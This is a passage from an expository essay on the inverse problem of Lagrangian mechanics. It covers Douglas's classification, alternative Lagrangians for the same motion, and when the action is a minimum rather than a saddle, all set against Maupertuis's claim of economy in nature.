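Three independent equations leave only p = q = r = 0, which settles Case IV. In the example, neither force depends on velocity, so p, q and r stay constant along each motion. Condition 4 is 2yp − 2xq − r = 0. Differentiating it once gives ẏp − ẋq = 0, and again gives xp − (x² + y²)q = 0. For almost all positions and velocities, the only solution to all three equations is p = q = r = 0.

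In Case III, two equations fix the proportions of p, q and r. The resulting matrix must have a non-zero determinant and satisfy the remaining differential conditions. For the pair with the spring, the determinant is zero. For ẍ = ty, ÿ = x, the two equations make p and r zero but leave q free, and L = ẋẏ + ½x² + ½ty² is a Lagrangian.

Douglas found Case II the most difficult and varied. The example in the table is its easiest part, since x and y are uncoupled and the sum of two one-dimensional Lagrangians is a Lagrangian for the system. When only one of the two can be separated off, whether a Lagrangian exists depends on further tests. One system that passes them is ẍ = (1 + ẋ² + ẏ²)/x, ÿ = 0, which describes a family of hanging chains if t is read as a horizontal distance.

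### From two coordinates to many

Douglas's scheme is hard to extend to more coordinates, because g has more entries and there are more cases to consider. Progress since the 1980s has come from studying the geometry of Φ. If Φ has n different eigenvalues, it picks out n directions. Loosely speaking, a direction separates if the motion along it can be worked out without knowing the motion along the others, as it can for y in Douglas's pair but not for x. Before 2014, mathematicians had two general results for any number of coordinates, one for systems in which every direction separates and one for systems in which Φ is a multiple of the identity.

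Do and Prince added tests that decide whether a system has a Lagrangian when exactly one direction fails to separate. They also proved a stopping rule for the search for a multiplier, which goes in rounds that may each narrow down the candidates. If q directions fail to separate and the narrowing has not ended by round q, the system has no Lagrangian. This rule led to a possible replacement for Douglas's four cases, which sorts systems first by the eigenvalues of Φ, then by how many directions fail to separate, and then by the round in which the narrowing ends.

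A system can survive the rounds of narrowing and still have no Lagrangian. One of their examples is ẍ = x, ÿ = 0, z̈ = ẏ/ż and ẅ = ẇ. Only one direction fails to separate and the narrowing ends at once, but a later differential condition rules out every multiplier. Their 2020 paper extends the analysis to systems with two directions that fail to separate. There too, similar-looking systems can differ, since ẍ = xż, ÿ = x, z̈ = x has a Lagrangian and ẍ = xẏ, ÿ = ẋ, z̈ = 0 has none.

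As of 2026, the two-coordinate problem has a full classification, and the general one has a detailed outline. Prince, Mestdag and Martín de Diego (2026), in *Variational Inverse Problems for Second Order ODEs with and without Constraints*, call Do's 2016 doctoral thesis the most comprehensive account for n equations. They study systems with constraints on velocity, such as a disk that rolls without slipping. The ordinary action principle gives the wrong equations for these systems because the constraint exerts a force. They derive the corresponding conditions but do not attempt a classification, which they expect to be very hard. They also show that a free particle and one under a magnetic type of force can move identically under the same constraint, because the constraint force compensates for the magnetic one.

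Another open question is whether a law of motion with a symmetry, such as being the same in all directions, has a Lagrangian with that symmetry. *Exterior differential systems on Lie algebroids and the invariant inverse problem* (2025) studies this for systems that move on a group of symmetries. It finds that a multiplier with the right symmetry guarantees that a Lagrangian exists, but that the Lagrangian may lack the symmetry.

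### Ways round a negative answer

A system that fails the Helmholtz conditions can still have an action principle if one changes what counts as a Lagrangian. The bluntest method, due to Harry Bateman, brings in one new variable for each equation and multiplies the two together. For Douglas's pair,

L = λ(ẍ + ẏ) + μ(ÿ + y),

and integration by parts removes the accelerations. Varying λ and μ gives back the original equations, and varying x and y gives λ̈ = 0 and μ̈ + μ = λ̇. This works for any equations whatever. The price is a system with twice as many coordinates, half of which nobody has observed, and Gitman and Kupriyanov, in *Canonical quantization of so-called non-Lagrangian systems*, warn that it is unclear how to interpret them. For the weight on a spring with friction, the extra variable is a second oscillator whose swings grow as those of the first die away. In the form above, L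 is also zero on every actual motion, which makes it a strange thing for nature to economize on.

Sergio Hojman and Luis Urrutia found a more economical method in 1981. Hojman, Gamboa and Méndez (2012), in *Dynamics determines Geometry*, describe it as a complete solution for first-order equations. The idea is to treat velocities as variables in their own right, which replaces n second-order equations with 2n first-order ones, and to use a Lagrangian that is linear in the rates of change. Let u and w be the velocities of x and y. For Douglas's pair, one such Lagrangian is

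L = (u + y)(ẋ − ẇ) − ½(u + y)² + wẏ − ½(w² + y²).

Varying x, u, y and w gives four equations equivalent to the original system, ẋ = u, ẏ = w, u̇ = −w and ẇ = −y. The paths being compared now include some on which u is not the rate of change of x. The equation ẋ = u is normally a definition, but here it follows from the principle.

Such a Lagrangian exists for every system of this kind, so we learn nothing about the motion from its existence. Gitman and Kupriyanov's general construction even starts from a solution of the equations of motion, in the form of a formula that recovers the initial state from the present one. Using a first-order Lagrangian does have consequences in quantum theory. Hojman and colleagues report that when a system has no ordinary Lagrangian, the position coordinates in the first-order version do not all commute after quantization. With the Lagrangian above, x and y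 could not both have exact values at once.

Gustav Herglotz proposed a third change in lectures of 1930: let the Lagrangian depend on the action accumulated so far. The action S is then no longer a plain integral but the solution of dS/dt = L(t, x, v, S), and the actual path makes its final value stationary. The equation of motion gains a term:

d/dt(∂L/∂v) − ∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂S)(∂L/∂v).

With L = ½v² − ½ω²x² − γS, the new term is −γv, which is the friction. Nothing in this L depends explicitly on time, which makes it look more natural than the exponential version. But solving for S, with S = 0 at the start, gives

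S(t₂) = ∫ e^{−γ(t₂ − t)} (½v² − ½ω²x²) dt.

This is the exponential action divided by the constant e^{γt₂}. It gives earlier contributions less weight, whereas the exponential action gives later ones more, but the stationary paths are the same. Subtracting γS from an ordinary Lagrangian therefore cannot yield Douglas's pair of equations. If it did, multiplying that Lagrangian by e^{γt} would give the pair an ordinary Lagrangian, and none exists.

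### What a Lagrangian tells us about a system

With a single coordinate, every law for the acceleration has a Lagrangian, even a law made up at random, so the existence of a Lagrangian is not evidence of purpose in nature. Some laws are excluded if the Lagrangian must be kinetic minus potential energy, with a constant mass and a potential that depends only on position and time. Then f cannot depend on velocity, so the weight with friction has no Lagrangian of this form.

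If L may depend only on time and the system's own positions and velocities, most laws of motion for two or more coordinates have no Lagrangian, and adding one spring can leave a law without one. Having a Lagrangian is therefore a substantive property, and it gives the defender of purpose more support than Maupertuis's analogy with thrift did. But the property depends on how the accelerations vary with positions and velocities, which the Helmholtz conditions test without reference to where a motion ends. A negative result also applies only to the equations as written. In a real device, x would probably push back on y, and equations that included this reaction might well have a Lagrangian.

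## How one motion can have many Lagrangians

The recipe that finds a Lagrangian for any system with one coordinate starts by choosing a multiplier g, which can have any non-zero value at time zero for each position and velocity. Different choices lead to different Lagrangians. Some of these differ only in appearance, but others assign very different actions to the same paths, so anyone who thinks that a ball aims at a stationary action has to say which action they mean.

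### Changes that make no difference

As Euler noted in 1753, multiplying the Lagrangian L by a non-zero constant does not change which paths are stationary. Less obviously, neither does adding the total time derivative of a function h(y, t) of position and time. By the chain rule, this derivative is ∂h/∂t + v ∂h/∂y, which looks like any other function of position, velocity and time, but its integral along a path is the value of h at the end minus its value at the start. *Dynamics* (2023) shows that every action therefore shifts by the same amount, since all the competing paths share their endpoints. Adding a constant b to L is the special case h = bt.

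For the ball, take h = 3yt. The Lagrangian becomes

L = ½v² − 7y + 3tv,

which seems to describe weaker gravity and some additional force that grows with time. However, the Euler–Lagrange equation is d/dt(v + 3t) = −7, which gives an acceleration of −10 as before. Since h is zero when the ball leaves the ground and again when it lands, even the values of the action are the same as before.

Lagrangians that differ only by a constant factor or a total time derivative are trivially equivalent. More broadly, physicists call Lagrangians s-equivalent if their equations of motion have the same solutions. Stichel points out in *Dynamical equivalence, commutation relations and noncommutative geometry* that s-equivalent Lagrangians are also dynamically equivalent, since trajectories describe classical dynamics completely.

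The multiplier g = ∂²L/∂v² helps distinguish the two relations. A constant factor in L reappears in g, and a total time derivative has no effect on g because it is linear in v. If the ratio of two multipliers varies, the Lagrangians are not trivially equivalent. The terminology is confusing. Wheeler, in *Not So Classical Mechanics*, calls such pairs "inequivalent" and then asks whether inequivalent Lagrangians are equivalent. *Geometry of Mechanics* (2024) uses "equivalent" for Lagrangians that differ only by a constant and a term that is, at least locally, a total time derivative.

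### From a constant of motion to a new Lagrangian

A constant of motion keeps its value along every actual path. One example is the ball's energy, E = ½v² + 10y, which stays at 50 joules throughout the two-second flight.

Suppose the Lagrangian L gives the motion ẍ = f(t, x, ẋ) and F(t, x, v) is a constant of motion that is never zero. Then there is another Lagrangian L′, with ∂²L′/∂v² = F · ∂²L/∂v², that gives the same motion. *Ambiguities in Quantizing a Classical System* (Redmount, Suen and Young) proves this for the case where time does not appear explicitly. The proof below also covers explicit time dependence.

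1. Because L gives the motion, its multiplier g satisfies dg/dt + g ∂f/∂v = 0. The product Fg satisfies the same condition, since d(Fg)/dt + Fg ∂f/∂v = g dF/dt + F(dg/dt + g ∂f/∂v), and both terms on the right are zero.

2. With one coordinate, any non-zero function that satisfies this condition is the multiplier of some Lagrangian. The recipe is the same as before: integrate Fg twice with respect to v, then add a suitable function of t and x. The result is L′.

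The Euler–Lagrange equation of L′ is Fg(ẍ − f) = 0. This is the old equation multiplied by F, and it has the same solutions because F is never zero.

The converse is quicker to prove. If two Lagrangians give the same motion, their multipliers both change at the relative rate −∂f/∂v, so their ratio stays constant along the motion. Torres del Castillo (2004), in *The Lagrangians of a one-dimensional mechanical system*, credits the two-way statement to a 1966 paper by Currie and Saletan. The idea goes back to the "last multiplier" of the nineteenth-century mathematician Carl Jacobi. *Lie Groups and Quantum Mechanics* (2008) notes that with one coordinate the last multiplier equals ∂²L/∂v², and that the ratio of two last multipliers is a constant of motion.

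A system with one coordinate has two independent constants of motion if their formulas may include time. For the ball, these could be the launch speed, v + 10t, and the launch height, y − vt − 5t². Any non-zero function of the two can serve as F. This agrees with Gitman and Kupriyanov, who find as many inequivalent Lagrangians as there are functions of two variables.

### An explicit formula

When time does not appear explicitly, there is a formula that gives L′ directly. The energy that belongs to a Lagrangian is v ∂L/∂v − L, which equals v² times the derivative of L/v with respect to v. Dividing by v² and integrating recovers the Lagrangian from the energy:

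L = v ∫ E(x, v)/v² dv.

With E = ½mv² + V(x), this gives the Lagrangian L = ½mv² − V(x). The sign of V(x) changes because the integral of 1/v² is −1/v.

The surprise is that any other constant of motion K(x, v) can take the place of the energy, as long as it depends on the velocity:

L = v ∫ K(x, v)/v² dv.

To check this, write I for the integral. Then ∂L/∂v = I + K/v and ∂L/∂x = v ∂I/∂x. Differentiating the first along a path and subtracting the second leaves

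∂K/∂x + (ẍ/v) ∂K/∂v = (1/v) dK/dt.

The Euler–Lagrange equation therefore requires K to stay constant, and K is the energy of the new Lagrangian. Torres del Castillo shows that replacing K with a function φ(K) multiplies the equation of motion by φ′(K), which is also a constant of motion.

Wheeler traces the subject back to Sophus Lie and says that Paul Dirac was well aware of the ambiguity. Kobussen in 1979, Okubo in 1980 and Yan independently showed how to construct infinitely many Lagrangians for one motion. Leubner extended the construction in 1981 to Lagrangians built from two constants of motion. By then Gelman, Saletan and Currie had conjectured that any non-trivial constant of motion without explicit time dependence can serve as the energy, and Yan and Leubner proved it. The result seems easy to miss, since Redmount and colleagues, writing decades after Currie and Saletan, thought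 it amazing that nobody had published it.

The formula also works with friction. An object that slows down according to ẍ = −γẋ has the constant of motion v + γx, because it loses speed in proportion to the distance it covers. For v > 0, the formula gives

L = v ln v − γx.

*Combining Symmetries and Helmholtz's Conditions to Construct Lagrangians* compares this Lagrangian with the exponential one, ½e^{γt}v². Their multipliers are 1/v and e^{γt}, and the ratio of the two is constant because v falls as e^{−γt}. We can therefore describe the motion without a Lagrangian that grows with time. But the alternative also has a defect, because its multiplier is infinite when v is zero, so it does not cover an object at rest, which the law of motion allows.

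### A second action for the oscillator and the ball

For a weight on a spring with mass and stiffness both equal to 1, the energy is ½(ẋ² + x²). Wheeler uses its square as K, and the formula gives

L = ẋ⁴/12 + ẋ²x²/2 − x⁴/4.

Here ∂L/∂ẋ is ẋ³/3 + ẋx² and ∂L/∂x is ẋ²x − x³, so the Euler–Lagrange equation is

(ẍ + x)(ẋ² + x²) = 0.

Setting the first factor to zero gives the ordinary oscillation. The second factor is twice the energy, which is zero only when the weight is at rest at the centre, and the ordinary equation also allows that state. This Lagrangian therefore has exactly the usual solutions, although it does not separate into kinetic and potential parts.

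The same method gives the ball a new action that we can compare with the old one. With K = ½E², the formula yields

L′ = v⁴/24 + 5yv² − 50y²,

and the equation of motion is E(ÿ + 10) = 0. For the flights y = a·t(2 − t), which last two seconds and peak at height a, the new action is 4a⁴/15 + 16a³/3 − 160a²/3.

| Peak height a | Action from ½v² − 10y | Action from L′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −32 | −443.7 |
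| 5 | −33.3 | −500 |
| 6 | −32 | −422.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 2,666.7 |

Both actions are stationary at the true height of 5 metres, but they rank the other flights differently. The usual action has the same value for peaks of 4 and 6 metres, while the new one is lower for 4. The usual action is also the same for a ball that stays on the ground as for one that rises 10 metres, while the new one is far higher for the 10-metre flight. We cannot tell which ranking is right by watching the ball, because it never makes any of these other flights. Redmount and colleagues make the general point that classical observation reveals only the paths for which the action is stationary, and that one would not normally expect this to determine the action itself.

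### Extra solutions

The ball's new action has another stationary path. The action's slope with respect to a is (16a/15)(a − 5)(a + 20), which is zero at a = 0 as well as at a = 5. The path with a = 0 is a ball that hovers unsupported at height zero for two seconds. This path violates Newton's law but satisfies the new equation, because the hovering ball has E = 0 and the factor E makes the equation true whatever the acceleration is.

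Wheeler considers such cases and suggests that they may be impossible with a single coordinate. He argues that K stays constant on a motion where the factor vanishes, and that a constant K should already mean the usual motion. This argument has a gap, because a motionless ball also has constant energy at any height, yet it is not following the usual motion. A factor that never vanishes, such as 1 + E², avoids the problem, which is why the theorem requires a non-zero F. Wheeler's claim that two Lagrangians may be equivalent only locally, for a limited range of positions and velocities, is better supported.

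### Newtonian and relativistic free particles

A particle with no force on it keeps its velocity, so any function of v is a constant of motion. Start from L = ½mv² and choose F = (1 − v²/c²)^(−3/2), where c is the speed of light. Integrating mF twice gives

L′ = −mc²√(1 − v²/c²),

which is the Lagrangian of a free particle in special relativity. The factor F is almost exactly 1 at everyday speeds and about 1.95 at 60% of the speed of light.

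This example matters because the second Lagrangian comes from a different and better physical theory, the relativistic one, and was not invented to illustrate non-uniqueness. In both theories, free particles move in straight lines at constant speed. Redmount and colleagues observe that we therefore cannot tell the theories apart by watching free particles that move slower than light. We can tell them apart by applying a force, because the same force produces a smaller acceleration in the relativistic theory.

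Wheeler shows that in three dimensions, too, nearly any function f of the speed can be the Lagrangian of a free particle. The momentum then points along the velocity and has size f′(v). It stays constant, which normally fixes both the speed and the direction. The exceptions are speeds at which f′ is zero or infinite. With f = (v² − 1)², a particle moving at speed 1 has zero momentum whichever way it moves, so the equation of motion allows it to change direction arbitrarily. In the relativistic case, f′ becomes infinite at the speed of light, and a particle with mass cannot move at that speed.

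Free fall in general relativity, which follows geodesics, the straightest possible paths in curved spacetime, also has many Lagrangians. In *FROM THE EQUATIONS OF MOTION TO THE CANONICAL COMMUTATION RELATIONS*, Ercolessi, Marmo and Morandi (2010) report the physicist Peter Bergmann's observation that, under mild conditions, any function φ(L) of the Lagrangian L gives the same motion. The Euler–Lagrange equation of φ(L) is the original one multiplied by φ′(L), plus a term proportional to dL/dt, which is zero because L is constant along the actual path.

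### Two equal springs

Now let a particle of mass 1 move in a plane, with a spring of stiffness 1 pulling it towards the centre in each direction. Its equations are ẍ = −x and ÿ = −y. At least three simple Lagrangians give them:

- L₁ = ½(ẋ² + ẏ²) − ½(x² + y²)
- L₂ = ½(ẋ² − ẏ²) − ½(x² − y²)
- L₃ = ẋẏ − xy

In L₂, the y part has the opposite sign, which does not affect the equation for y. In L₃, varying x gives the equation for y, and varying y gives the equation for x. If the particle moves only along the x axis, then y and ẏ are zero, and so is L₃. The action is therefore zero for every path along that axis, including paths that no spring would produce. Picking out the right motion requires comparing it with paths that leave the axis.

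Gitman and Kupriyanov's work explains where these come from. When forces come from a potential, a constant matrix can serve as the multiplier if it is symmetric, has a non-zero determinant and commutes with the matrix of the potential's second derivatives (the order in which one multiplies them does not matter). For two equal springs, the second matrix is the identity, which commutes with everything. So for any constants p, q and r with pr − q² ≠ 0,

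L = ½p(ẋ² − x²) + q(ẋẏ − xy) + ½r(ẏ² − y²)

is a Lagrangian. If the springs have different stiffnesses, the two matrices commute only when q = 0, which rules out L₃ but not the counterpart of L₂.

Romero and Zamora, in *A continuum of Hamiltonian structures for the two-dimensional isotropic harmonic oscillator*, give continuous families of this kind using energies rather than Lagrangians. One runs from the energy of L₃ to the energy of −L₂. Ercolessi and colleagues note that Lagrange, who mocked the search for final causes in mechanics, had already given an example of a linear system with two alternative descriptions.

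### Why the construction stops at one coordinate

Multiplying the old multiplier by the energy gave us more Lagrangians for one coordinate, but it fails for the two springs. Suppose the old multiplier is the identity matrix and we multiply it by a conserved quantity F, such as the energy. The new multiplier has F in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. One of the Helmholtz conditions requires ∂g_ab/∂v_c = ∂g_ac/∂v_b. Taking a = b = 1 and c = 2 gives ∂F/∂v₂ = 0, and exchanging the coordinates gives ∂F/∂v₁ = 0. So F cannot depend on velocity, and a function of position and time alone stays constant along every motion only if it is a constant number.

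The same argument works for any multiplier with two or more coordinates. A new Lagrangian that is not trivially equivalent has to change the proportions of the matrix's entries, and the other conditions often do not permit that. *Higher-order Abel equations* (2009) gives a geometric reason why one coordinate is different. With one coordinate, position and velocity form a plane, where any two ways of measuring area differ only by a factor.

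A weaker link with constants of motion remains. Torres del Castillo (2014), in *Constants of motion associated with alternative Hamiltonians*, gives a short proof of a theorem that Hojman and Harleston published in 1981. If g and g′ are the multipliers of two Lagrangians for the same motion, the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of every power of g′g⁻¹ is a constant of motion. The constant may be trivial. For L₁ and L₂, the traces alternate between 0 and 2 as the power increases, so they give no information about the motion.

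### Central forces in three dimensions

Henneaux and Shepley studied a particle that a force pulls towards a centre, or pushes away from it, with a strength that depends only on the distance. They found in 1982 that in three or more dimensions such a particle always has Lagrangians beyond the usual one. Stichel gives their family explicitly, in terms of the angular momentum. Its simplest member for a particle of mass 1 is

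L′ = ½v² − V(r) + κJ/r²,

where r is the distance from the centre, J the size of the angular momentum and κ any constant.

The extra term, J/r², is the rate at which the line from the centre to the particle turns, so its integral is the total angle turned. This angle equals the length of the track that the line traces on a sphere of unit radius around the centre. A particle under a central force stays in one plane, so the track follows a great circle. Great circles make the track's length stationary, just as straight lines do in a plane. Each motion that makes the usual action stationary therefore also makes the integral of the extra term stationary, for any central potential.

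In two dimensions the extra term makes no difference, because J/r² is then the rate of change of an angle and therefore a total time derivative. In three dimensions it changes the multiplier in the direction perpendicular to the orbit from 1 to 1 + κ/J. The trace of g′g⁻¹ is 3 + κ/J, so this time the theorem yields a nontrivial constant of motion, the angular momentum.

The new multiplier is infinite when J is zero, so L′ does not properly describe a particle that moves straight towards the centre. If κ is negative, the multiplier also has no inverse at J = −κ, and the equations of L′ no longer determine every component of the acceleration.

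### How common non-uniqueness is

Every system with one coordinate has more than one Lagrangian. For several coordinates, Redmount and colleagues argue that alternative Lagrangians "should be the rule rather than the exception", since there is no reason to expect the stationary paths to determine a single action. But they give no example with more than one coordinate, and they overlook how much the definition of a Lagrangian demands. The action must be the integral of a single function of position, velocity and time, and the Helmholtz conditions show how restrictive this is.

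In Case III of Douglas's classification for two coordinates, the conditions fix the proportions of the multiplier's entries. Two multipliers can then differ only by a factor, which we have seen must be constant. So a Case III system has at most one Lagrangian, apart from trivially equivalent ones, and a Case IV system has none.

Many familiar systems belong to Case III. Take a particle of mass 1 in a plane with potential V(x, y), and write V_xx, V_xy and V_yy for the second derivatives. The multiplier again has entries p and q in the top row and q and r in the bottom row. These are constant along each motion, since the force does not depend on velocity, and the remaining algebraic condition is

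(p − r)V_xy = q(V_xx − V_yy).

If the ratio of V_xy to V_xx − V_yy stays constant as the particle moves, this may hold with q nonzero or with p and r different. If the ratio changes, the only solution is p = r and q = 0, which is the textbook multiplier times a factor. The ratio gives the direction in which the force varies most steeply. For two unequal springs, this direction is the same everywhere, so there are many Lagrangians. For a planet moving in a plane, it points at the sun and turns as the planet moves, so the textbook Lagrangian is the only one. Yet the same orbit has a family of Lagrangians when we treat it as a motion in three dimensions. A single orbit therefore does not determine the number of Lagrangians, which depends on the full set of motions the law allows.

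How many Lagrangians a motion has also depends on which kinds we allow. For a free particle in three dimensions, Prince and colleagues allow only the usual kinetic energy, a potential and a term linear in velocity, like the one for a magnetic force. This leaves only the usual Lagrangian and those that differ from it by a total time derivative. It excludes the relativistic Lagrangian and the other functions of speed.

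*The inverse problem of the calculus of variations* (2009) states that no general formula gives the number of Lagrangians for a system with several coordinates. It also states that if a single fourth-order equation has a multiplier, that multiplier is unique up to a constant, unlike the multiplier of a second-order equation.

In *Equations with infinitely many Lagrangians*, Fairlie (1993) calls non-uniqueness "not generic" but "not uncommon" for fields, which have a value at every point of space. In the two-dimensional case, the multiplier is a single function that has to satisfy two equations. They normally determine it up to a constant factor, but if they are not independent, some freedom remains. Fairlie gives examples with infinitely many Lagrangians, but most don't respect the symmetries of space or of relativity, which rules them out for physics.

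Ercolessi and colleagues suggest that alternative Lagrangians can arise when a law of motion has a large group of symmetries, as it does for free particles, equal springs and central forces. Textbooks and philosophers also favor these systems, along with the ball and the pendulum, which have one coordinate. The usual examples therefore make non-uniqueness look more common than it is. A believer in purpose could reasonably reply that a particle in a less regular potential has just one Lagrangian to aim at, although its sign and scale would still be arbitrary.

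## When the action is a minimum and when it is only stationary

Even when a system has only one Lagrangian, its path does not always minimize the action. The Euler–Lagrange equation guarantees only that the action is stationary, which could mean a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. At a saddle, some small changes to the path raise the action and others lower it, just as the ground at the top of a mountain pass rises in some directions and falls in others. In *On a general Method of expressing the Paths of Light* (1833), William Rowan Hamilton proposed the name "Law of Stationary Action". He described the principle of least action as "suggested by questionable views, but established on the widest induction".

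### The second variation

Change the true path y to y + εη, where η is zero at both ends. For L = ½mv² − V(y), the terms proportional to ε cancel because the path is stationary. The largest term left is

½ε² ∫ [ m(dη/dt)² − V″(y) η² ] dt,

where V″ is the rate at which the slope of the potential changes with position. This term is the second variation. If some deviations η make it positive and others make it negative, the path is a saddle.

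In his 1786 study of the second variation, Lagrange thought that a path was a minimum whenever this variation was positive for every deviation. *The principle of stationary action in the calculus of variations* (López, Molgado and Vallejo, 2012) states that this condition is not quite enough, because the second variation must also exceed some fixed multiple of the squared size of the deviation. The paper also gives the formula for other Lagrangians, in which ∂²L/∂v², the multiplier g, replaces the mass m, and ∂²L/∂y² − d/dt(∂²L/∂y∂v) replaces −V″.

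For the ball in the air, V″ is zero, which is why no deviation lowers its action.

### An oscillator loses its minimum after half a period

Now take a weight of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness ω², so that V″ = ω². Let it move for a time T along a true path, and add the deviation a·sin(πt/T), a single arch that is zero at both ends. Over the whole time, sin² and cos² both average one half, so the action changes by

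(a²T/4) [ (π/T)² − ω² ].

This is positive if T is shorter than half a period, π/ω, and negative if T is longer. The formula is exact because the Lagrangian has no terms above second order.

A deviation with n arches, a·sin(nπt/T), changes the action by (a²T/4)[(nπ/T)² − ω²]. *When action is not least* (Gray and Taylor, 2007) builds every possible deviation as a sum of these waves, whose effects on the action also add. The table gives the change in action for a = 1 and ω = 1, which makes half a period 3.14 seconds.

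| Duration T | One arch | Two arches | Three arches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.73 | +4.43 | +10.60 |
| 3.14 | 0 | +2.36 | +6.28 |
| 4 | −0.38 | +1.47 | +4.55 |
| 7 | −1.40 | −0.34 | +1.42 |

When the motion lasts 2 seconds, every deviation raises the action, so the true path is a minimum. When it lasts exactly half a period, a deviation shaped like a single arch leaves the action unchanged. At 4 seconds the true path is a saddle point, and beyond a full period there are two independent ways to lower the action.

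These figures apply to every motion of the weight, including rest. A weight that rests at the centre for 4 seconds has an action of 0, while a path that goes out 1 metre and back in one arch has an action of −0.38. Going out 10 metres gives −38, and the action keeps falling without limit as the distance grows. So for any journey lasting longer than half a period, no path of least action exists, and a defender of Maupertuis can't say that the weight just missed such a path.

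### Where neighbouring paths meet again

Weights that leave the same point at the same moment with different speeds all meet again half a period later. Carl Jacobi discovered in the 1830s that the action stops being a minimum at such meetings. Mathematicians call the starting and meeting points conjugate, and physicists often call the meeting point a kinetic focus. *The Least-Action Principle*, a paper on cosmology, takes the latter term from William Thomson and Peter Tait.

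Gray and Taylor borrow an example from the mathematician E. T. Whittaker to explain the connection. On a sphere, the shortest route from the north pole follows a meridian, as long as it stops before the south pole. If the route continues 1,000 km past the south pole, a traveller could instead go down a neighbouring meridian and join the original route at the south pole after the same distance. This alternative has a corner at the pole, and cutting the corner makes it shorter than the original route.

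The kinetic focus occurs at the first time after launch when ∂x/∂v₀ = 0, where x(t, v₀) is the position at time t and v₀ is the launch speed. A slightly different launch speed then makes no difference to the position. For the oscillator, x = (v₀/ω) sin ωt, which gives t = π/ω. For the ball, y = v₀t − 5t² and ∂y/∂v₀ = t, which is never zero after launch.

For a particle with one coordinate and L = ½mv² − V, Gray and Taylor prove that the action is a minimum if the path ends before its kinetic focus and a saddle if it ends later. Whether a path has a kinetic focus depends on V″. The force pushes diverging neighbouring paths back towards each other where V″ is positive. They keep separating where V″ is zero or negative, so the action is always a minimum for a particle that stays in such a region.

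The half-period limit on the minimum is specific to the ordinary spring. For launches from the centre, Gray and Taylor find that the minimum lasts about 0.65 of a half-period if the potential is proportional to x⁴. It lasts 4/3 of a half-period if the potential is proportional to |x|, as it roughly is for a star moving up and down through the plane of a galaxy. Friction also delays the focus. With the exponential Lagrangian for a damped spring, López and colleagues' formula puts the focus at time π/√(ω² − γ²/4). If ω = 1 and γ = 1, that is 3.63 seconds, compared with 3.14 without friction. If ω = 1 and γ is 2 or more, the weight never oscillates and the minimum never ends. *When action is not least for systems with action-dependent Lagrangians* (2022) finds the same change from minimum to saddle for Herglotz-type Lagrangians.

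For a planet moving in a plane, the action is a minimum for up to one full orbit, because orbits that leave a point at the same speed but in different directions all return to it after the same time. If we also allow paths that leave the plane, the limit falls to half an orbit, because a slightly tilted orbit crosses the original one on the far side of the sun. The action for the Earth's motion from January to October is therefore a minimum among paths in its plane, but a saddle point when paths outside the plane are included.

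A saddle probably also explains why Strang and colleagues' pendulum search left the expected swing. A search that only lowers the action will leave a saddle as soon as noise moves it off the saddle point. The search settled on a motion that stays near the top of the pendulum's circle, where V″ is negative, which favours a minimum.

### Why the action is never a maximum

In each row of the table, the entries eventually become positive as the number of arches grows. A ripple with n arches adds kinetic energy in proportion to n², while its effect on the potential energy doesn't grow with n. On the 4-second journey, a ripple 1 centimetre high with 100 arches raises the action by 0.62, while a single arch 1 metre high lowers it by 0.38.

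The argument works for any potential. Gray and Taylor trace it to Jacobi and conclude that when L is kinetic minus potential energy, no true path maximizes the action. Lagrange was therefore wrong to say that the action is always a maximum or a minimum. Gray and Taylor easily found about two dozen textbooks that also allow a maximum, and admit that they had made the mistake themselves. Even the light's path in the concave mirror is a saddle point if we compare it with wiggly paths as well as straight ones.

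### The same motion under another Lagrangian

Ripples raise the action only if the multiplier g is positive. Reversing the sign of L reverses the sign of g and turns every minimum into a maximum, but a saddle remains a saddle.

With one coordinate, a change of Lagrangian can affect whether the action is a minimum only by reversing the sign of the second variation. If L′ gives the same motion as L, the left side of its Euler–Lagrange equation equals the left side of L's equation multiplied by a constant of motion F. The second variation depends on how this product changes when the path changes slightly. Since the left side of L's equation is zero on a true path, the change in F contributes nothing, and since F is constant along the path, it comes outside the integral. The second variation of the action for L′ is therefore F times that for L.

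We can check this with the ball's alternative Lagrangian, v⁴/24 + 5yv² − 50y², for which F is the energy. Near the true peak of 5 metres, the usual action rises by 1.33(a − 5)² and the alternative one by about 66.7(a − 5)². The ratio is 50, the ball's energy in joules. The two actions rank nearby flights in the same order, but they rank flights far from the true one differently.

This helps those who believe nature is economical, since they only have to choose the sign that makes g positive. But the argument requires g to be a single multiplier. With several coordinates, g is a matrix, which can be positive in one direction and negative in another.

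For the particle on two equal springs with ω = 1, the action under the usual Lagrangian is a minimum for any journey shorter than half a period. The mixed-sign Lagrangian L₂ reverses the y part, so a deviation in y changes the action by the negative of the amount in the table. On a 2-second journey, a single arch in x raises the action by 0.73, and one in y lowers it by the same amount. At exactly half a period, one arch has no effect, but two arches raise the action by 2.36 in x and lower it by as much in y. For any duration, a fine enough ripple raises the action in x and lowers it in y, so under L₂ the path is always a saddle.

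Someone who believes that nature is economical will prefer whichever of the two Lagrangians gives a minimum. But some systems have no Lagrangian that gives one. The pair ẍ = ty, ÿ = x has L = ẋẏ + ½x² + ½ty², and every other Lagrangian for it is trivially equivalent to this one. Equal ripples in x and y raise the action and opposite ripples lower it, so no motion of this system has a least or greatest action over any time interval, however short.

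Whether a flight is a minimum can also depend on whether the action is S or Maupertuis's own quantity, ∫mv ds. A 1 kg ball thrown at 20 m/s can land 20 metres away by a low throw at 15 degrees or a high lob at 75 degrees, with the same energy. According to Gray and Taylor's analysis, the lob is a minimum of S, which compares paths that take the same time. But it is a saddle of ∫mv ds, which compares paths with the same energy, because for that action the lob passes its kinetic focus before it lands. The lob's ∫mv ds is 584, against 396 for the low throw.

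### From economy to stationarity

The claim that nature economizes over a whole journey fails even for a weight on a spring. It also makes the economy depend on when an observer stops the clock. The weight's action is the least possible over the first 2 seconds but not over the first 4, although the weight moves the same way during those first 2 seconds whichever interval we choose.

The best reply is to claim that nature is economical only over short stretches. Gray and Taylor show that, when L is kinetic minus potential energy, a path obeys the law of motion exactly when every short enough piece of it has the least action. The pieces must be short in length as well as in time. In an x⁴ potential, infinitely many motions connect two given positions in a given time, however brief, because a faster particle can cross back and forth more often. Only the shortest of these paths minimizes the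 action.

This version is true of springs and planets, but it gives up much of what made the principle look purposeful, because only the force at each point matters and the final destination does not. It also does not hold for every Lagrangian. López and colleagues criticize authors who say that it does, and the pair of equations ẍ = ty, ÿ = x is a counterexample.

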